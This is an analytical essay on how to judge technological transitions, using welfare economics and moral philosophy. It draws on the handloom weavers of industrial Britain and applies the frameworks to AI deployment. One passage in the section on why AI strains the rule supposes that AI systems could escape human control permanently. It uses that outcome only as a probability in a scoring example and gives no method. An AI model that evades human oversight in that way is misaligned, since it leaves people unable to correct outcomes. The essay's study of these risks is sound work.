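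The test may still be useful as a test of economic efficiency, which is how Graaff (1989) treats it in *Kaldor on Welfare*. A technology that fails it wastes resources, but passing does not rule out that people were treated badly. Kanbur adds that anyone who calls an uncompensated change an improvement is valuing a pound lost by a poor person the same as a pound gained by a rich one, and should defend that judgement openly.

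Kanbur gives an example with two equally poor people. One version of a reform gives the first person 100 and takes 30 from the second. A redesigned version costs 10 to arrange but gives each of them 30. The first version produces a larger total, 70 against 60, but Kanbur prefers the second because no poor person loses. Designing such a package for every reform would be difficult, so Kanbur suggests a permanent safety net that keeps everyone above an agreed minimum. Governments could then judge most reforms by their effect on total income, because the safety net would protect the poorest losers.

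### Whether Britain paid its losers

The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for protection. In May 1808 the MP George Rose asked permission to introduce a bill to limit the fall in their wages. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Rose did not believe in minimum wages but had the consent of both masters and journeymen. Parliament never passed the bill. In February 1809 Lancashire weavers petitioned for a minimum wage. Hansard records that the MP Davies Giddy immediately opposed it as "the most ruinous principle which could be adopted in any country".

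Parliament had become less willing to set a minimum wage. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, a minimum-wage bill passed its second reading without opposition in 1795. In 1811 a committee reported on weavers' petitions from Manchester, Bolton and Paisley, which appear in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, but the weavers still got no minimum wage.

Handloom weavers were still petitioning Parliament in the 1830s. In May 1834 the MP John Maxwell requested an inquiry into the distress of 500,000 of them (Hansard). This number probably included weavers of wool, linen and silk, since cotton had never employed that many. After committees had investigated for two years, Maxwell told the House that the matter involved "almost the existence of a million of people" (Hansard, *Hand-loom Weavers*). John Fielden, who had revived the idea of a minimum wage in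 1835, presented another petition in December 1837. It described visits to 876 weaving families in Manchester, where 3,274 people lived on the income from 1,740 looms. The petitioners said their distress was worse than in any earlier year (Hansard).

As compensation, a minimum wage might have helped weavers who kept their work, but it would also have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms. Cash from general taxation would have avoided that problem, but it would have been expensive. By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, making up the fall in weekly pay between 1806 and 1820 for everyone weaving in 1806 would have cost about £108,000 a week. The cotton factories' entire wage bill in 1820 was about £65,000 a week. Much of the gain had gone to buyers of cheaper cloth, some of whom lived abroad, where Parliament could not tax them.

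The Poor Law, which let parishes top up low wages, was the closest thing Britain had to Kanbur's safety net. Parliament weakened it in 1834, the same year that Maxwell asked for his inquiry. The Poor Law Amendment Act aimed to end wage top-ups for people fit to work and to help them only inside a workhouse. Many northern towns resisted and kept paying relief to people in their homes, but nationally, on Szreter's figures, spending on relief fell by about half as a share of income.

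Parliament could compensate people for a change, and did so when it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. It granted slave owners £20 million and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Compensation depended more on property and political influence than on how much people had lost. Even if British industrialisation passed the Kaldor-Hicks test, meaning that its winners could have compensated losers such as the weavers, they mostly didn't.

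### Earlier people paying for later ones

By 1860 many of the weavers of 1820 were dead, so even generous winners could no longer have paid them. In section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) discusses two writers who were troubled by this kind of arrangement. Alexander Herzen thought human development involved "chronological unfairness", because people who live later profit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifices. Immanuel Kant was disconcerted that earlier generations should carry burdens for the sake of later ones, when only the last would live in the finished building.

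Rawls considers these feelings natural but misplaced. Economic benefits flow only forward in time, and since nobody can change that, it is neither just nor unjust. Injustice can arise only in how institutions deal with it. But Rawls also rejects adding up gains and losses as in the £50 example, because with a long enough future, such a sum could justify almost any sacrifice by a poor generation for much richer ones.

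Rawls instead proposes a just savings principle. He imagines people who must agree on how much each generation should save, without knowing which generation they belong to. They must choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls expects them to choose a low saving rate for poor societies and a higher one for richer societies. Once a society can securely support just institutions, it need not add to its capital. Rawls does not give figures, and thinks the argument can only rule out extremes.

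By this standard, the rise in investment that Allen describes may not have been too much for Britain as a whole. The stronger complaint is about who bore the losses. Later generations cannot compensate earlier ones, but that does not excuse leaving the weavers uncompensated, because mill owners and cloth buyers were alive at the same time and could have helped them.

Defenders of end-state scoring can reply that every generation inherits benefits as well as bearing losses. People who started work in 1800 had roads, canals and a new smallpox vaccine that earlier people had made possible. The weavers also had cheap yarn, thanks to machines that had put hand spinners out of work. This reply works well for a whole cohort but is weaker for an exposed group, because everyone in a cohort shares the inheritance while a few trades may bear most of the loss.

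It also fails for whichever generation starts saving first. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) illustrates the problem with invented living standards. If nobody saves, every generation gets 2. If they all follow the savings rule, the first generation gets 1, the second gets 3 and all later ones get 5. Picchio argues that people who didn't know their place in the sequence would still choose to save, because they could gain a lot and even the worst result would be bearable. A worker whose wages stood still might accept that reasoning, but it is much harder to apply to a weaver who lost more than half his pay.

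### Judging before the end

Hicks acknowledged that economists can tell only "after the event" whether people have organised production in the best way. For a technology that takes a century to settle, that judgement comes too late to help anyone. According to Econlib, British income per person, in 1970 dollars, was an estimated $399 in 1760, $498 in 1830 and $804 in 1860, so three-quarters of the rise came in the last thirty years. An optimist in 1830 could not have proved that the big gains were still to come.

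However, people can make the same promise about a technology that never delivers. An assessor should therefore name the end date and the expected gains in advance, and treat a missed date as evidence against the forecast. As Kanbur reminds us, the short term also matters. Someone who loses a job still has to pay rent during the five years the economy may take to provide another.

The end state can also depend on what happens during the transition. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where all service firms use AI and each decides whether to keep its team of specialists. A full team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each sales dollar after paying for AI. But the team costs the same whether business is good or bad. Its members also spend their wages locally, while AI fees leave the region.

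Suppose a firm's full team costs $200,000 a year and half a team costs $100,000. After AI fees, the firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 50 cents with half a team. Its sales depend on what other local firms do.

| | Other firms keep full teams | Other firms keep half teams |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | $1,040,000 | $960,000 |
| Profit with a full team | $424,000 | $376,000 |
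| Profit with half a team | $420,000 | $380,000 |

In either case, the firm earns most by doing what the others do, so both outcomes can last, even though every firm is better off when all of them keep full teams. In the model, two regions with the same technology and the same remaining teams can reach different outcomes because their firms expect different levels of demand. Rebuilding is costly because firms have to recruit and train people and re-establish routines. If too few teams survive, rebuilding may no longer be worth the expense.

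This is a theoretical result for regions that buy AI from elsewhere, and it assumes that displaced workers do not quickly find other local income. But skills could disappear in simpler ways. If firms stop hiring beginners for ten years, nobody may have the experience to check the AI's work. Companies that grow rich during a transition could use their money to shape the laws that govern them afterwards. People who feel cheated may also resist later changes that would help them, and Kanbur notes that resistance uses up resources even when it fails.

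Early hardship can also improve later outcomes through path dependence, if Allen is right that high profits made later wage growth possible. An assessor therefore has to find out which losses lead to later gains and which do lasting damage.

### Why AI strains the rule

In Allen's account, British wages eventually rose because new machines still needed workers, which made labour scarce. Economists such as Anton Korinek think AI could end that scarcity. If an AI system can do the same work as a person for $10 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person more. As computing gets cheaper, this limit on wages falls, and further investment adds AI workers instead of making human workers scarce. Output could keep growing indefinitely without wages ever catching up.

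Acemoglu and Johnson take a less extreme view. They think wages can still rise if enough new work appears. But the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected, so a recovery like Britain's is possible but not automatic.

Optimists have good reasons to expect workers to end up better off. People have often predicted that machines would make workers permanently poorer, yet average wages in industrial countries have risen enormously since Ricardo raised that worry in 1821. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, appeals to that record. Writing about Britain, the historian Max Hartwell argued, in Econlib's summary, that few theories can explain why real wages would fall while labour productivity is rising. AI might also remain too costly for some work,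 and customers may go on preferring human teachers, nurses or performers. Human labour would then still be scarce in those jobs.

Even if wages collapsed, incomes would not have to. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income, and AI triples that income while wages fall to zero. A fifth of the new income would be enough to replace all the lost wages. Compensation would be far more affordable than it was in 1820. Whether anyone would pay it is less certain, because workers whom employers no longer need can't strike for a share and might have only their votes to rely on.

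The range of possible end states is also wider than it was for steam. AI systems could escape human control, perhaps permanently, leaving people unable to correct the outcome. Because one possibility is this bad, an assessor has to give each end state a score and a probability, multiply the two, and add up the results, rather than rely on a single forecast.

Suppose today's conditions score 100, and AI leads either to a lasting score of 200 or, if people lose control, to a lasting score of 10. On a simple average, deploying AI scores better than keeping today's conditions as long as the chance of losing control is below about 53 per cent. On the logarithmic scale that Jones and Klenow use for consumption, the limit is about 23 per cent. Past transitions can't be used to estimate that chance, because earlier technologies such as the power loom could not have taken control away from people.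 An assessor can still report the limit for readers to compare with their own estimate of the risk.

However, the alternative to deploying AI now is usually deploying it later rather than never. Suppose a ten-year delay would lead to the same good end state with a slightly lower risk of losing control. Strict end-state scoring gives no weight to losses during the delay, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it. Many people who defend rapid deployment by pointing to a prosperous future would object that, for those ten years, patients would miss out on better treatment and poor families on higher incomes. They would be right to count those losses, but then they also have to count the losses of workers whom a faster rollout displaces.

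## Scoring by the whole path

Path scoring counts the years that end-state scoring leaves out, whether people spend them out of work or waiting for a cure. A transition went well if the weighted sum of everyone's welfare across all periods is higher than in the chosen counterfactual. The result depends heavily on two weights, one for how late a gain or loss comes and one for how badly off the person is.

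### Building the formula

Let u be one person's welfare in one year, expressed as a consumption equivalent. A person with a u of 10 lives as well as someone who consumes 10 a week with average health, working hours and security. Simply adding up every u would count a unit of welfare the same whoever received it.

To give more weight to people who have less, the assessor replaces u with u^(1−η)/(1−η), or with log u when η is 1. The number η is called inequality aversion. If one person has half as much as another, an extra unit for the poorer person counts the same as one for the richer person when η is 0, twice as much when η is 1, and four times as much when η is 2.

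The weight for time is the discount factor, 1/(1+δ)^t, where δ is the discount rate and t is the number of years since the start. The score adds up the results for every person i in every year t:

S = Σₜ Σᵢ [1/(1+δ)^t] × [uᵢₜ^(1−η)/(1−η)]

The total is in units that nobody can interpret, so it helps to convert each year's figures into an equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution:

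Equally distributed equivalent = [mean of u^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η))

The assessor transforms each person's welfare, averages the results and then reverses the transformation. When η is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the assessor uses the geometric mean instead. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their welfare levels.

Suppose a weaver has 4 and a mill manager has 16.

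| η | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.4 |

As η rises further, the answer approaches 4, the weaver's welfare. For someone who accepts an η of 1, the answer of 8 means that the pair could lose a fifth of their combined welfare without making things worse overall, provided they shared the rest equally.

The formula can mislead when the population grows. If η is 2, each person's score is −1/u, which is always negative, so every extra person lowers the total however well they live. Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving in 1928, took future population as given, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, but nobody can do that for industrial Britain. The simplest solution is to compare the equally distributed equivalent for each year, though this leaves open whether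 a larger population is itself good.

### Whether later welfare should count for less

The table shows how large a gain fifty years from now would offset a loss today.

| Discount rate | Weight of a gain 50 years from now | Gain needed then to offset a loss of 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 0.23 | 4.4 |

Discounting gives more weight to early losses than to later gains. At 3 per cent a year, a handloom weaver's loss in 1820 counts more than four times as much as an equal gain to a factory worker in 1870.

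Ramsey thought it wrong to discount welfare just because it comes later. He called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Yet he had discounted the future himself in a talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggests, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), that in the talk Ramsey was describing his personal attitude, while in the paper he was describing what a society should do.

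*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, gives arguments for and against a rate of zero. At that rate, a government should not care whether it builds a hospital today or an identical one in 140 years. At 0.5 per cent, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years. A rate of zero can also require a poor generation to make the kind of sacrifice that Rawls objected to. In one survey of economists, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 per cent, which the report also recommends.

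Rawls's objection is a weak reason to discount later welfare, because a higher η also reduces the sacrifice required of early generations. A higher η protects them because they are poor, which is a better reason than when they happen to live.

Extinction gives a different reason to discount future gains, since a gain is worth nothing if nobody is alive to enjoy it. But the discount rates that people use for this imply surprisingly high risks. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year means about a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within a century, and 1 per cent a year means about 63 per cent. Ordinary deaths are no reason to discount, because other people will be alive to receive the benefits. Freeman and Groom also keep extinction out of the discount rate, partly because policy can change the risk. This reason is especially strong for AI, because the speed of deployment may affect the risk.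 An assessor should instead attach probabilities to the outcomes, as with end-state scoring.

The most widely accepted reason for discounting applies to money, because an extra pound matters less to someone richer. In the Ramsey rule, the discount rate for money equals δ plus η times the growth rate of consumption per person. With Freeman and Groom's figures, that is 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5, or about 2.4 per cent a year. After adjusting this for rare disasters, market evidence and the risk of a typical project, they recommend 3 per cent for the first thirty years, compared with the 3.5 per cent HM Treasury had been using.

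This reason works only if the people who gain later are richer than the people who lose now. On Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so a labourer in 1830 was no richer than one in 1800. AI would surely count among the largest projects, which may change the growth rate itself. Freeman and Groom advise against applying a standard discount rate to such projects and recommend a full analysis of welfare.

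### Priority for the worse off

A person can give more weight to the worse off without thinking that inequality is bad. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* explains the difference using a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family with one healthy child and one disabled child can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment.

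| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The units measure benefits, so a unit helps each child equally. Utilitarians, who add up welfare without weights, would choose the suburb. Someone could choose the city because it makes the children more equal, or because they think a benefit matters more when it goes to the worse-off child, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. In the path formula, the city scores higher only when η is above about 1.9, so even someone who gives substantial priority to the worse off could choose the suburb.

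The two views differ when the better off lose and nobody gains. If the healthy child fell ill and dropped to 10, the children would be equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to count this as an improvement in one respect, which is the basis of what Parfit calls the levelling down objection. A prioritarian sees no improvement because, as Rendall puts the view, a person's absolute position is what matters, whether or not anyone else is better off.

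The formula alone does not show which view someone holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by a sum of transformed welfare, as the path formula does within each year. But any such ranking is mathematically equivalent to a ranking by total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. According to Voorhoeve's *Matthew D. Adler* (2013), Adler wants governments to use this kind of sum for large policies and choose the policy with the highest expected total.

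### What people and governments use for η

Most evidence on η concerns money. Groom and Maddison (2019) combined four methods in *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* and arrived at 1.5. One method finds the η at which income tax, given how steeply it rises, imposes an equal sacrifice on every taxpayer. This gives about 1.5 for Britain. Another method, based on how much people pay for insurance, gives about 2.2. Taxes reflect political bargaining as well as fairness, and insurance reflects how people feel about their own risks, so neither directly measures what people think society owes the poor.

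HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.0 for comparisons over time, while the Treasury uses 1.3 for comparisons between rich and poor people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. Moving money from the richer person to the poorer one is then worthwhile even if about 58 per cent of it is lost.

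In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults about life satisfaction instead of money. Respondents rated how important it was to raise someone by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey fixed the importance of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers imply an η of 0.48. People who said the questions made no sense to them gave answers implying almost no priority for the worse off, while η was 0.61 among those who found the questions completely clear.

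The 0.48 is consistent with the higher figures. An extra pound already adds less satisfaction to a rich person's life than to a poor person's, and the survey measures only the additional priority that people want to give to the dissatisfied. The path formula here uses consumption equivalents, so its η has to cover both effects. A range of 1 to 1.5 is a reasonable starting point, with 0 and 2 as checks. An assessor who measures life satisfaction directly should use a lower η.

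The value of η can change which outcome ranks higher. Parfit compares a world where half the people have 100 and half have 200 with one where everyone has 145. At an η of 1, the unequal world is equivalent to everyone having 141, so the equal world is better. At an η of 0.48, it is equivalent to everyone having about 146, so the unequal world is slightly better.

### A bad decade in a good life

The path formula weights each year separately. Many philosophers would instead add up each person's welfare over their whole life, then give priority to people whose lives go badly. Nagel, whom Wagland quotes, says equality concerns the quality of people's lives "from birth to death".

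A weaver lives on 20 a week from the age of 15 until he is ruined at 45, and then on 5 until he is 55. An apprentice lives on 5 for his first ten working years and then on 20 for thirty. Both average 16.25, so the lifetime view rates both lives the same as one spent entirely on 16.25. Weighting each year separately with an η of 1 makes both lives equivalent to a steady 14.1, because the decade on 5 counts extra.

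McKerlie's *Priority and Time* (1997) defends giving some priority to people who are badly off at a particular time. Relieving intense suffering seems especially valuable, even if the rest of the person's life has been good. A parish in 1820 might have had to choose between helping the ruined weaver and helping a labourer who had always lived on 12. On the lifetime view, the labourer comes first, even though only the weaver is going hungry.

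McKerlie and Larry Temkin also consider whether equality between whole lives is enough. If masters and servants swapped places halfway through life, everyone's life could be equally good overall, yet half the people would always be serving the other half. In *Equality, Priority, and Time*, Kappel thinks such cases should lead people to rethink their concern for equality rather than the lifetime view. In *Dimensions of Equality* (2001), McKerlie agrees at least that priority is easier to apply to particular times than equality is.

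Defenders of the lifetime view can reply that the good years go to the same person who had the bad ones, and so compensate them in a way that gains to a stranger may not. People willingly accept hard years of training for a better career, and a rule that penalises every bad year would count against choices they were glad to have made.

This reply works well for the apprentice if he chose his trade and his family could support him while he learned it. It works less well for the weaver, who did not accept ruin at 45 in return for good wages at 20, and who could live on his earlier wages only if he had saved them. An undiscounted sum does not reflect this difference, because the order of the years does not affect the total. Discounting makes the problem worse, because if the two men are the same age, the weaver's life scores higher for having its good years first.

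An assessor can combine the views by using one η for differences between years within a life and another for differences between lives. If lives are equally long and there is no discounting, using the same η for both gives the same ranking as weighting every year separately. Setting the within-life η to 0 gives the lifetime view. A low but positive within-life η seems right for most people, with a higher one for losses they could neither foresee nor insure against.

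### The cost of delay

A score for the whole path also has to include the harm a slower rollout does to people who wait longer for cheaper goods and better medicine, including patients who die before a treatment arrives.

Suppose a slower rollout spares 600,000 workers a 40 per cent fall in consumption for ten years but delays a 2 per cent gain for 60 million people by two years. Everyone starts from the same level of consumption. With η at 0, the worse off get no extra weight, and the loss avoided equals the gain forgone, at 2.4 million person-years of consumption. With any higher η, the slower rollout scores better because the workers' losses are concentrated. If protecting the workers requires a five-year delay, the faster rollout scores better unless η is above about 3.3.

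Priority for the worse off can also favour speed, since few people are worse off than a patient dying of a disease that AI might help to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines when to develop AI far more capable than people, from the point of view of those already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and giving priority to the worse off makes the best date for developing it earlier still.

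These results depend on whose welfare is counted. Bostrom leaves out people who have not yet been born, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that other important factors would affect the best overall timing. An expected total also gives a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies the same weight as the certain death of a tenth of the population, although the first could end humanity. Still, anyone who proposes a delay should estimate how many people it would harm. A government could speed up medical uses of AI while slowing others, so opponents of a delay should show that the promised cures depend on a faster rollout.

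### Errors in path scores

Comparing only the steady states before and after a transition gives every year in between a weight of zero. On Allen's figures, British real wages in 1900 were about 2.5 times their 1780 level. If they had grown at a constant rate, they would have been 58 per cent above the 1780 level by 1840. They were only 12 per cent above it, so workers in 1840 earned almost 30 per cent less than they would have under constant growth, even though both paths lead to the same wage in 1900.

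Averages can include an unstated choice of η. The ordinary mean uses an η of 0. Jones and Klenow's formula already implies an η of 1, so applying another η to its result would penalise the same inequality twice. Discount rates based on average income have the same problem, because average income can grow while most people gain little. *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent* (Emmerling, Groom and Wettingfeld, 2017) proposes a rate based on the median person. If average income grows by 2 per cent a year and median income by 1 per cent, switching to the median lowers the rate by one percentage point at an η of 1.

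An assessor can easily discount twice by accident. Suppose someone will gain £100 in fifty years, when they will be twice as rich as people are today. With an η of 1 and a discount rate on welfare of 0.5 per cent, that gain is worth about £39 to people now. The assessor can reach this figure by halving the £100 because the person is richer and then discounting at 0.5 per cent, or in one step by discounting the full £100 at the Ramsey rule's rate of 1.9 per cent. The Ramsey rate already allows for the person being richer, so an assessor who uses it and also halves the £100 gets only about £19.

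## Scoring by the worst-off cohort, and comparing the rules

A transition that ruins a few people can still get a good path score if enough others gain. Worst-off scoring doesn't let those gains offset the losses, but its supporters disagree about who the worst off are. Under their different definitions, three different people in the same town could count as the worst off.

### Three people with a claim to be worst off

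Under the simplest version, which economists call maximin, the best transition is the one whose lowest level of welfare is highest. If two transitions tie, a refinement called leximin compares the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe leximin as giving the worse off absolute priority.

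Rawls applied a similar idea to economic institutions. His difference principle requires a society to choose the economic system that does most for its least advantaged class, provided the system also protects basic liberties and fair opportunity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). Maximin would allow a vast increase in inequality if it made the poorest people slightly better off, as Temkin (2001) points out in *Inequality*, even though people often call Rawls's principle egalitarian.

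In another version, the assessor calculates each person's loss by subtracting their welfare in the transition from their welfare in the counterfactual, then prefers the transition whose largest loss is smallest.

Under the last version, the assessor looks for the person with the strongest complaint. This approach comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people must object individually and on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* examines a model in which a complaint is stronger the more a person loses compared with the best alternative on offer, and the worse off that person would be. An assessor can calculate a complaint's strength by transforming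 the two welfare levels with an η, as in a path score, and taking the difference. At an η of 1, whoever loses the largest percentage of their welfare has the strongest complaint.

Here is an invented town in which each version picks someone else.

| | Without the machines | With the machines | Loss | Percentage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm labourer | 27 | 25 | 2 | 7% |
| Hand spinner | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
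| Weaver | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |

The labourer has the lowest level, the weaver has the largest loss, and the spinner has the strongest complaint. Who has the strongest complaint also depends on η. When η is 0, a complaint is equal to the loss, so the weaver's is the strongest. When η is very high, the labourer's is the strongest.

Voorhoeve uses the example of a local council to show why losses might matter. The council can improve a park, which leaves Ann with 49 units of welfare and Bob with 52, or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea, which leaves her with 79 and Bob with 48. Under maximin, the council should improve the park, so Ann forgoes 30 units so that Bob can have 4 more. Under the complaint model, it should remove the wall. But if Bob had 4 units with the park and none without it, the complaint model would also favor the park, because the same 4 units matter more to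 someone so badly off.

Temkin uses "complaint" differently, to mean how much worse off someone is than other people through no fault or choice of their own. A parent who freely makes sacrifices for a child has no such complaint. Temkin suggests that inequality can seem especially unfair when a few people bear all of it while almost everyone else does well. That fits the handloom weavers, a small minority of British workers. Yet Temkin also finds it plausible that inequality is worse when more people are badly off, so complaints in this sense can't settle how much a group's size should matter.

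### When tiny gains beat huge ones

Under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who remain better off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives the example of medical procedures that keep patients barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them. John Harsanyi likewise argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that the rule leads to absurd decisions.

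Rawls replied that such cases would not arise in practice because real economies are "close-knit", meaning that gains to the better off also improve the position of the worst off. Arrow answered that it is easy to think of exceptions, such as cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. The weavers are another exception, since their pay fell by more than half while the cotton trade grew. Arrow also noted that if everyone's welfare did rise together, maximin would be unnecessary, because it would recommend the same policies as a simple sum.

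The problem is worse between generations. If the earliest cohort is the poorest, anything it saves lowers the minimum, so strict maximin would forbid the saving that makes later cohorts richer. Rawls rejected using the rule across generations, warning that it would allow either no saving or too little to improve people's conditions (cited in Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long, 2007, *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*).

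Comparing complaints has a similar problem with the number of people affected. In one of Parfit's cases, Blue and a million other people will die at 30. A doctor can give Blue forty more years, or give everyone, including Blue, five more. Blue's complaint against sharing is that he would lose 35 years of life, and nobody else would lose more than five if the doctor favoured Blue. The complaint model therefore implies that the doctor should favour Blue, which Parfit considers clearly false. Some of Scanlon's followers accept conclusions like this, while others look for ways to let people pool their complaints.

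Voorhoeve gives a case in which following the complaint model leaves even whoever comes last worse off. On a circular island, 900 people have a disease that worsens every day until they are treated. If the doctor takes one road, they wait 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 900 days. If the doctor takes the other, the person who would have been last is treated on day 2 and everyone else two days later than before, so the waits run from 2 to 901 days. The second road is better under the complaint model, because it spares one person 898 days of decline and adds only two for each of the others. But the wait at every place in the queue, including the last, is then a day longer.

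Voorhoeve concludes that an assessor should look at how good each position is, regardless of who occupies it. In Britain's case, rescuing the weavers would be no improvement if it left an equal number of spinners just as poor. However, the argument assumes that nobody has a prior entitlement and that the status quo has no special standing. Workers in a transition have usually trained, married and borrowed money in reliance on the jobs they had. That is a reason to give their losses some extra weight, but not enough to justify making every position worse.

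Voorhoeve discusses three distributions of welfare, already adjusted to give priority to the worse off. These distributions could represent three ways of introducing a machine.

| | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Charlize | 4 | 5 | 7 |

B beats A, because Bob's complaint against A is 2.5 and Ann's against B is 2. C beats B, because Charlize's complaint against B is 2 and Ann's against C is 1.5. But A beats C, because Ann's complaint against C is 3.5 and nobody's complaint against A exceeds 3. Voorhoeve doesn't think this cycle is irrational, since people lose different things in each comparison. Still, a government that compares rollouts two at a time could switch from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

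### Why people keep the rule anyway

These objections are not decisive, because adding up gains and losses has problems of its own. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is crushed, and repeated shocks are causing him great pain. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many millions are watching. But if we add up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would justify making Jones wait.

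Most people want to protect Jones and also want a large enough gain for many to outweigh a small loss for one. It is surprisingly hard to have both. Suppose we accept two rules:

- A poor person should have 10 more if it costs each well-off person 1, however many of them there are.
- One person may lose 1 if at least 100 others gain 2 each.

Suppose there are 3 poor people and 3,300 well-off people. Helping the poor people one at a time gives each of them 10 and takes a total of 3 from every well-off person. Each later step takes 1 from a poor person and gives 2 to each of 100 well-off people. After 33 of these steps, spread evenly among the poor people, every well-off person has gained 2 and each poor person has lost 11. Every step counts as an improvement under the rules, but all 3,303 people end up 1 worse off than they started.

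These numbers follow a proof in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) that no consistent ranking can obey both kinds of rule and also prefer outcomes that are better for everyone. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) had reached a related result in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. They assume that copying the whole population, person for person, should never change which outcome is better. On that assumption, anyone who always refuses to impose a large sacrifice on the worst off for tiny gains to the well off has to accept maximin in full.

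Sakamoto avoids the problem by requiring the gainers to be a large enough share of the population instead of a fixed number. This means dropping Fleurbaey and Tungodden's assumption about copies, but dropping it seems reasonable when judging a transition, where the population is given. Sakamoto's requirement would let large gains to most later cohorts outweigh a small loss to an early one, while still protecting an early group from being ruined so that others get slightly cheaper cloth.

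### How finely to divide people

A score based on the worst-off group depends heavily on how large the groups are. Rawls first suggested defining the least advantaged as people with half the median income or less, or as unskilled workers. Both groups are broad, so the average for either could rise while one trade within it collapsed. Rawls later added that the least advantaged are people who take a full part in economic cooperation, and left serious disability to other principles. A displaced worker who had given up looking for work would fit that definition poorly.

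Temkin holds that only individuals matter morally, so even if spinners are poorer than weavers on average, helping a comfortable spinner at the expense of a destitute weaver makes things worse. But scoring a whole country by its worst-off individual doesn't work, because among millions of people someone is always close to starvation, with or without machines. The lowest individual level would reflect illness, crime and errors in the records more than technology.

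Dividing people into many small groups also makes it easy to find one that lost out. A historian who compares two hundred trades in forty counties will find some that did terribly by chance. An assessor should therefore define groups before looking at the results, based on how much the technology was likely to change their work, and set a minimum group size. The assessor should also report a figure for each group's poorest members as well as its average. The International Panel on Social Progress's *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026) likewise recommends looking at inequality within subgroups as well as between them.

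As in path scoring, the answer can also depend on whether the assessor compares whole lives or single decades.

### A floor with a path score above it

A guaranteed floor keeps much of maximin's appeal with fewer drawbacks. The assessor rejects any transition that pushes people below a set minimum and ranks the rest by their path scores. Rawls considered such a rule, which he called restricted utility, and admitted that it was much harder to argue against than ordinary utilitarianism.

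Rawls still preferred the difference principle. Under restricted utility, once everyone has the minimum, poorer people have no claim to a share of further growth, and they can even be made to lose so that others gain. Rawls feared this would produce a discouraged underclass that felt it had no part in society. He also expected constant disputes over the minimum, with richer people trying to reduce it.

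The worry about an underclass is weaker if the path score gives priority to the worse off, because gains just above the floor then count for more than gains at the top. The dispute over where to put the floor is harder to avoid. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) finds that philosophers have written almost nothing about how to choose it. The paper describes two proposals. One is to ask what a reasonable, free and caring person would consider necessary for a minimally good life, and the other is to let citizens decide through fair democratic procedures.

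One floor may not be enough during a transition. A minimum income protects the farm labourer in the invented town, but not the weaver who falls from 100 to 60. A limit on how much anyone can lose in a few years would protect the weaver, and the two rules could be used together.

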